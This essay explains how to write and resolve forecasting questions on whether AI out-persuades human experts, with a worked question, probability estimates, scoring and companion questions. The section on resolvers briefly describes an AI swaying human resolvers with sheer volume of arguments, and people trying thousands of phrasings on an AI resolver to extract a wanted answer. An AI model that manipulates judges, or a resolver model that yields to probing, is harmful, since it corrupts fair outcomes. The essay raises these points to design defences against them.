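When no study is likely to measure the outcome that matters, a panel of experts can settle the question. The writer might name five people who have run persuasion experiments, give them a definition and a deadline, and have each vote before seeing the others' answers. If each expert is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. The real figure will be lower, because experts read the same papers and share blind spots.

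A panel of experts can handle evidence that the question's writer didn't foresee. It might weigh a strong laboratory result against a failed field trial, which a fixed threshold can't do. But forecasters then have to predict how the experts will judge the evidence as well as what the AI will do. Linch and Tadepalli accepted the same experiment but disagreed about what it showed. They would probably vote differently on whether AI is "superhuman", so the choice of panel could determine the outcome. Naming the members in advance is fairer than choosing them after the evidence is in, and one or two named reserves can replace anyone who resigns.

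Another option is to ask forecasters what share of a large panel will give a certain answer. The resolver then only has to count the answers, and the question nearly always resolves. However, readers may mistake the forecast for a probability.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked its members what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid, as the best match for AI progress by 2030. Early summaries reported the average answers as if they were the chances of each scenario. Two invented forecasters show why that is wrong:

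| Forecaster | What they believe | Expected share choosing "rapid" | Chance that most of the panel chooses "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Exactly a quarter of the panel will choose it | 25% | 0% |
| Ben | A one-in-four chance that everyone will choose it, otherwise nobody | 25% | 25% |

Ana and Ben give the same answer to the survey but disagree about what will happen. A question about persuasion should therefore ask either "What percentage of the panel will say that AI out-persuades professionals?" or "Will at least half of the panel say so?", and its title should make clear which. A forecast on either question is not the probability that AI actually out-persuades professionals, because the panel can be wrong.

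### Markets that depend on a study, and paying for one

In a conditional market, traders bet on what a study would find if someone ran it. They might bet on whether an AI would beat trained human teams at getting people to break a commitment, with all trades cancelled if no eligible study appears by the end of 2028. The price is then an estimate of the AI's chance of winning if such a study appears by that date.

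The conditions under which a study happens may be unusual. Suppose a funder pays for the experiment only if a small pilot goes well for the AI. Traders know this, so they bid the price up to 70%, even if they think the AI would win only 40% of the time in a randomly chosen study. Both figures can be right. A reader who treats 70% as the AI's general chance of winning makes the same kind of mistake as the early readers of LEAP.

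A lottery can remove this bias. The organisers write ten conditional questions, open a market on each, and promise to run one of the ten experiments, chosen at random after trading closes. A promising pilot therefore can't affect which experiment they run. Each question has only a 10% chance of paying out, so the stakes or prizes need to be larger to make research worthwhile for forecasters. The organisers pay for one experiment and get ten forecasts that people had reason to take seriously.

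The surest way to have a resolution source is to commission it. Hackenburg's canvasser study gives a rough idea of the price. Its 975 conversations with canvassers, at a median of 14 minutes, come to about 228 hours, or £32,000 at the canvassers' rate of £140 an hour. Three groups of 1,000 people to persuade, paid £12 an hour for perhaps 20 minutes each, would add £12,000. The total of £44,000 leaves out prizes, software, waiting time and the researchers' salaries, so the full cost would be considerably higher. A government or a large charity could afford that, but it is too much for a hobbyist's question.

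The contract for a commissioned study can set the delivery date, name the file with the deciding number and require the researchers to preregister the analysis, which would prevent later disputes about which version counts. A company that sells AI should not be the sponsor, since it would have an interest in the result. The sponsor should commit to publishing whatever the study finds. One experiment can still be wrong by chance, and two smaller ones in different laboratories would better protect against a software mistake or an unusual group of volunteers.

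### Traders who already know the answer

Researchers and many people around them know their results before the public does. Hackenburg and colleagues began collecting data about eight months before their paper appeared. The debaters they coached for the second study knew roughly how the first had gone. The debaters' bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. It averaged about £8.50, so anyone who knew the formula could work out who had won.

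Insiders can make a market's price more accurate, which is some reason to let them trade if the market is meant to give early warning. But other people will stop forecasting if they expect to lose to someone who has seen the data, and the market will then be useless until insiders trade. On a site without money, insiders still distort the scores that are supposed to show who forecasts well.

The problem is more serious when insiders can affect the outcome. A researcher who had bet on a donation lead of at least 12 points would have profited from the November revision. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Hackenburg and colleagues declare no competing interests, but a question writer should not create the temptation. Researchers can also delay a paper until after a deadline, which would resolve some questions NO and annul others. In early 2025, some OpenAI staff presumably knew that the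 company was about to remove persuasion from the framework. They could have bet on that knowledge if a real-money market had counted a missing rating as NO.

The simplest protection is to close the question before the researchers begin to analyse their data. This is easy for a commissioned study, because the sponsor controls the timetable. If the study has not been announced, the rules can exclude trades or forecasts made after an eligible study began collecting data. A site with Metaculus-style scoring could do this by ending the scoring period early, but an exchange would have to reverse trades, which is messier. The rules should also bar the study's authors, participants, funders and reviewers, though on an anonymous site this does little to deter dishonest people.

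### Resolvers who can be talked round

Any resolver who listens to arguments can be persuaded by them. This is a minor problem on most questions, but on questions about AI persuasion, the AI being asked about may be able to influence the resolution. Traders already use chatbots to write their comments, and the persistent user on Manifold sent messages that looked partly machine-written. If an AI changes minds mainly by producing more claims than a human can, a resolver who has to read 300 comments before deciding is very vulnerable to it.

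The best defence is to leave the resolver little to decide. The answer to "Is the number in the first row of the results file at least 5.0?" is hard to dispute. Where judgement is unavoidable, each side could submit one statement of at most 500 words by a fixed date, so that neither gains by writing more. Several resolvers could then decide separately and publish their reasons, and none of them should hold a position in the market or know its price.

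An AI resolver would avoid the usual flattery and bribes, but people can try thousands of phrasings on a copy of the same model until one produces the answer they want, then post that phrasing in the comments. The AI should therefore receive only the criteria and the official source, and a human should check its answer before anyone is paid.

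## A question written, forecast and scored from start to finish

Suppose someone claims that by the end of 2028 AI will out-persuade experts even when it writes no faster than they do. In the best test so far, Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly human speed, and its lead over coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). The next study's result is therefore uncertain, and the claim is specific enough to turn into a question.

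### A poor first draft

> Will a study show by 2028 that AI is more persuasive than human experts, even at human speed?

Most readers would think they understood this draft question but would argue about it as soon as a relevant paper appeared. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to what goes wrong in technical forecasting questions, has names for most of the draft's faults.

One problem is that the wording is ambiguous. "Experts" could mean champion debaters or people with a marketing degree, and "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends.

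The draft is also underspecified, meaning it doesn't cover results that could easily happen. The guide's example is a journal article finding that speech-recognition software beats people in some domains but does worse in most others. A persuasion study could just as easily find that AI is more persuasive than people on housing but less persuasive on immigration.

A resolution is spurious when it satisfies the question's wording but not its purpose. The guide describes a question about deaths in the politically contested South China Sea that could have resolved YES because a battleship accidentally ran over a fishing boat. The question here could resolve spuriously if 40 students preferred an AI's slowly typed slogans to a lecturer's.

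The last relevant fault the guide describes is the trivial pathway, where the answer depends on something other than what the question is about. Its example is a question about superhuman play at Angry Birds, which turned out to depend on whether anyone competent worked on the game. Slowing an AI down is useful to scientists and to almost nobody else, so the answer to the draft question depends largely on whether another team will do it.

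### The final text

> **Will AI lead human experts by at least 3 points in the first eligible study of persuasion at human writing speed published between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028 (UTC)?** An eligible study randomly assigns at least 1,000 different consenting adults (the persuadees) to a live typed conversation with either an AI or a human expert, with at least 400 persuadees in each group. It covers at least five issues, and average agreement at the start is no higher than 70 out of 100 on any of them. At least 15 experts take part, each of whom has spent two years in a job that consists mainly of persuading people or has reached the semi-finals of an international debating championship. They may train with AI beforehand but may not use it during the conversations. The AI's average reply is at most 15% longer than the experts', and its words per minute, counting the wait before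 each reply, are at most 15% higher. Both sides have the same maximum number of turns and minutes. The lead is the AI group's average agreement immediately after the conversation minus the expert group's, on a 0–100 scale. Resolvers convert other scales in proportion. They use the main comparison in the plan that the researchers registered before collecting data, or the one with the most persuadees if the plan names several. If the paper omits that comparison, resolvers may calculate it from public data or ask the researchers. If neither works, the study is not eligible. The question resolves YES if the lead is at least 3.00 points and its 95% confidence interval is entirely above zero, and NO otherwise. Resolvers use the most precise figures in the latest version public six months after the study first appeared, and that result decides the question even if other evidence contradicts it.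 Only the first eligible study to become public counts, or the one with more persuadees if two appear on the same day. Anyone may submit a study until 31 January 2029, and if none is eligible, resolvers annul the question. Forecasts made after the deciding study began collecting data do not count.

### What the clauses are for

The title is clumsy because it has to match the criteria. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check on whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the text below it, and "Will AI out-persuade experts by 2029?" would be much stronger. By default, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not what one source reports. This question is about one source, so the writer has to state in the text that the published result decides it.

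The study must have 1,000 *different* adults because one person can supply several conversations. In the first three studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, 4,055 people supplied 16,088 conversations, about four each. A control group is optional because measuring the AI and the experts against the same control group and subtracting one effect from the other gives the same lead as comparing the two directly.

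The rule about issues matters because a team could influence the result through its choice of topics. In those experiments, the unrestricted AI's lead over humans ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across the ten policies. It was 8.7 points among people with fairly low starting agreement (the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those with fairly high agreement (the 75th).

Fifteen experts is a low minimum, but it excludes a study of three gifted canvassers, from which we could learn little about anyone else. The experts can't use AI during the conversations because the comparison is meant to be with humans alone.

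The speed clause was the hardest to write. In 2026 the researchers based the AI's limits on the debaters' first study, but the debaters wrote longer messages and took more time over them after coaching. The AI averaged 55 words every 92 seconds, or about 36 words a minute, while the coached debaters averaged 59 words every 110 seconds, or about 32 words a minute. A 10% tolerance would have excluded the best existing experiment, because the two speeds differed by 11%.

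People also kept talking to the slowed AI for more turns, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation, compared with the debaters' 280. The question allows this because keeping someone talking can be seen as part of persuading them. A question writer who disagrees could cap the total word count. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, written by a former competitive debater, says the verdict mostly depends on what counts as a fair comparison.

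Requiring preregistration would not by itself stop researchers from choosing their main result after seeing the data. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which covers mostly medical research, estimates that 29–37% of studies had at least one mismatch between the main outcome in the plan and the one in the paper. In psychology, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies for *Comparing dream to reality* and found that only two had followed their plans without deviation. Nine others disclosed none of their deviations. The question therefore uses the comparison in the plan, wherever the paper reports it.

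The submission deadline gives resolvers a short list to check instead of the whole scientific literature. Resolution time matters because Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that careful resolution by a person took 13 minutes on average, and that some of the hardest cases required proof that an obscure event had *not* happened.

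### The probability that one study passes

The forecast needs three ingredients, and only one of them comes from data.

The 2026 interval is 3.3 points wide. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.84 points (3.3 / 3.92). A new study of similar size should miss the true lead by about that much.

The second ingredient is a belief about the true lead in 2028. This example *assumes* a bell curve with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts 95% of the probability between −1.9 and +3.9. These numbers are illustrative, but the mean is loosely based on the two studies. The unrestricted AI beat uncoached debaters by 6.0 points in the first study and its own slowed version by 4.2 in the second, so the slowed AI might have beaten uncoached debaters by about 1.8. It tied with coached debaters. A future study could use either kind of expert, and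 a mean of 1 is roughly halfway between the two results. That leaves almost no allowance for better models, so a forecaster who expects progress should choose a higher mean.

The study's result varies because the true lead is unknown and because the study is imprecise. The two sources of variation combine like this:

standard deviation of the result = √(1.5² + 0.84²) = 1.72

The threshold of 3 is 2 points above the mean, or 2 / 1.72 = 1.16 standard deviations. About 12% of a bell curve's area lies beyond that point, so a single study has about a 12% chance of passing. Planners of clinical trials use the same method and call the result "assurance". At this precision, any lead of 3 points or more also has an interval above zero, because the interval extends only 1.65 points either side. The interval rule could change the result only if the standard error were above 1.53 points.

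The probability depends heavily on the margin the question requires. If the question required only a statistically significant lead, 1.65 points would be enough, and the probability would rise to 35%.

A smaller study is more likely to pass when the forecaster expects a result below the threshold, because extra noise makes an estimate above it more likely. With 500 people in each group and one conversation each, the standard error would be about 1.3 points if precision depended only on the number of conversations, and the probability of a pass would be 16%. This is a good reason to set a minimum study size, arguably one higher than 1,000.

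### The probability that a study appears

Finally, the forecast depends on the chance that someone publishes an eligible study in time. Of the 12 comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues found for December 2022 to May 2025, only four had over 1,000 participants, and none compared an AI with experts in live chat. Since then, Hackenburg and colleagues have run one study of the right kind.

One study in about four years is a rate of about 0.25 per year. If studies arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. The field is growing and the 2026 tie gives researchers a reason to run a follow-up, but recruiting experts is expensive. We assume a 50% chance of at least one study, and also that a study is equally likely to appear whether or not the AI is really ahead.

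If "no study" meant NO, the answer would be 0.5 × 12%, or about 6%. Under the final text, resolvers annul the question if there is no study, so forecasters should ignore those futures and enter 12%. The choice of mean affects both figures:

| Assumed mean lead in 2028 | If "no study" means annulment | If "no study" means NO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4% | 2% |
| 1 point | 12% | 6% |
| 2 points | 28% | 14% |

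According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. This one has a 50% chance of being annulled, so some forecasters will reasonably decide not to spend an afternoon on it. The writer can help by posting a second question, "Will an eligible study appear by the end of 2028?", which will almost certainly resolve. Multiplying the two forecasts gives back the 6%.

### If several studies appear

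Now suppose three eligible studies appear, each as precise as the 2026 one, and the question resolves YES if any one of them passes. If the true lead is 2 points, each study has a 12% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one does is 31%. If the true lead is 3 points, those chances are 50% and 88%. Averaging over the assumed range of true leads raises the probability of YES from 12% to about 21%, although AI is no more persuasive than before.

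Treating the three studies as independent would give 1 − 0.88³, or about 32%, which is too high. Their random errors are separate, but all three depend on the same true lead, so if that lead is small, all three will probably fail.

Counting only the first eligible study fixes this and brings the probability back to 12%. Averaging all three would be better science and would give about 10%, because averaging removes some of the noise. But resolvers would have to wait until the deadline and then combine studies with different experts and issues. The first-study rule is also imperfect, because teams with exciting results may publish sooner.

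### Scoring the forecast

The Brier scores (squared errors, so lower is better) would be:

| Forecast and rule | YES | NO | No study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, where "no study" means NO | 0.8836 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| 12%, where "no study" means annulment | 0.7744 | 0.0144 | No score |

The forecaster who entered 6% has a 94% chance of an excellent score, but more than half of that chance comes from the possibility that nobody runs the experiment. On a site that resolved questions as NO when no result was reported, someone who knew nothing about persuasion could look very skilled by entering 5% on every question of this kind.

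A single score also can't show whether 6% was a better forecast than 12%. If the true probability is 6%, forecasting 12% worsens the expected score by only 0.0036.

### Resolving three imagined studies

Before posting the question, the writer should try it on invented results.

**In a clear pass**, a university publishes a study of 2,400 people and 30 canvassers in March 2028. The AI writes 34 words a minute and the canvassers 31, and their replies are about equally long. The AI leads by 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.6 to 6.2. No revision appears within six months, so the question resolves YES in September.

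In one borderline case, a study of 1,000 people reports a lead of 3.2 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.8. Five months later the team fixes a coding error, and the new abstract gives the lead as 3.0 while the results table gives 2.96. The question resolves NO because the resolution rules use the most precise figure in the version public at six months, which is below 3. This is harsh, since 2.96 and 3.00 are practically the same evidence, but any threshold will be harsh in some cases. Without those two rules, people would argue about rounding in the comments.

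In one study of 5,000 people, a slowed AI beats ordinary crowd workers by 6.0 points, with an interval from 5.0 to 7.0. This is the largest and most precise of the three studies, but it isn't eligible because crowd workers aren't experts, so the question stays open. Resolving NO would be a mistake, because the study didn't test the claim. Under the first draft of the question, somebody would have argued for YES because the press release called the crowd workers "experienced communicators".

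### Three companion questions

The main question covers typed conversations and the opinions people report straight afterwards. Each companion question below changes one of those features. The companion questions keep the main question's dates, minimum size and rules on plans, versions, first studies and annulment, but drop the speed limit on typing.

> **Lasting effect.** Will AI still lead experts by at least 2 points, with a 95% interval above zero, when researchers survey the same people again four to eight weeks after a typed conversation? At least 60% of each group must answer the second survey.

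This guards against counting a brief or polite shift as a changed mind. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the AI's effect remained after a month. If the same share of its lead over debaters and canvassers remained, the lead would be 1.7 to 2.5 points, so a threshold of 2 leaves the answer open. The question sets a minimum response rate because people who enjoyed the conversation may be more likely to return. That minimum is achievable, since about 69% of persuadees in the 2026 attitude studies answered a survey many months later.

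> **Real donations.** Will people who chat by text with an AI give a larger share of their earnings to charity than people who chat by text with professional fundraisers? The difference must be at least 5 percentage points, and its 95% interval must be entirely above zero. Each person must have earned at least £20 before hearing about the charity, and the researchers must pass the donations on.

The fault here is that people were donating money they had just been given. An AI beat canvassers by 14.7 percentage points when people were giving away a £1 bonus, but studies with other designs have found much smaller effects. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), AI-written appeals received 52.7% of the money people donated and human-written ones received the rest. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize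 with the Against Malaria Foundation, and neither AI nor human advice changed their decisions. This makes the £1 result look like an unreliable guide to larger sums, though the two results don't directly contradict each other, because the human advisers in the £97 study were other participants, not fundraisers, and nobody had the money yet.

> Will AI lead experts by at least 3 points, with the 95% interval for that lead entirely above zero, when both speak aloud to the persuadees and nobody sees a transcript? The AI and the experts must each argue for and against every issue equally often.

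This one guards against assuming that a result from text applies to speech. Experiments with talking AIs exist, but they have lacked the necessary comparison with human persuaders. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes. The AI moved them 9.6 points on a 100-point scale when it held that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 3.8 when it held that feminism had gone too far. The question requires both sides because of this gap. No human persuader took part, and the researchers describe evidence comparing voice agents with humans as sparse. Moore and colleagues also found that a talking AI changed minds, but their study had only 24 people, who could read a transcript as they talked.

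Speech also naturally limits how fast an AI can communicate, because people couldn't understand one that talked at five times the normal rate. Of the three companions, this is the closest to a second test of the original claim.

### What each pattern of answers would mean

| Main question | Companions | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| YES | Spoken YES | Strong support, since AI wins under two different limits on speed |
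| YES | All NO | AI is better at short typed debates, but the advantage may not extend much further |
| NO | Lasting and donations YES | The claim fails, but AI that writes at full speed still has effects that matter |
| NO | Spoken YES | Mixed: voice may help AI, or one of the studies may be a fluke |
| NO | All NO | The claim fails, and AI's known lead looks brief, cheap and confined to text |
| Annulled | Any | Nobody has tested the claim, and the spoken result is the nearest hint |

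A YES on the main question would be more informative than a NO. With the assumed mean of 1 point, a YES should raise a forecaster's estimate of the true lead to about 3.2 points, while a NO should lower it only to about 0.7, because the forecaster already expected a NO. Even after a YES, there would be a 44% chance that the true lead was below 3 points and the result was due to chance. A single YES would therefore be a good reason to repeat the experiment, but not to treat the question as settled.

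The answer about donations should not be used in place of a missing answer about opinions, or the reverse. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, how much people said they learned from the conversations had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change across versions of the AI, but −0.15 with petition signing. An AI limited to human speed can teach people less, so the limit might cause it to lose a debate about policy but not a donation.

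Even with four YES answers, the results would apply only to people who take part in the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the chatbot's subject never came up for 40% of the people assigned to the covert version.
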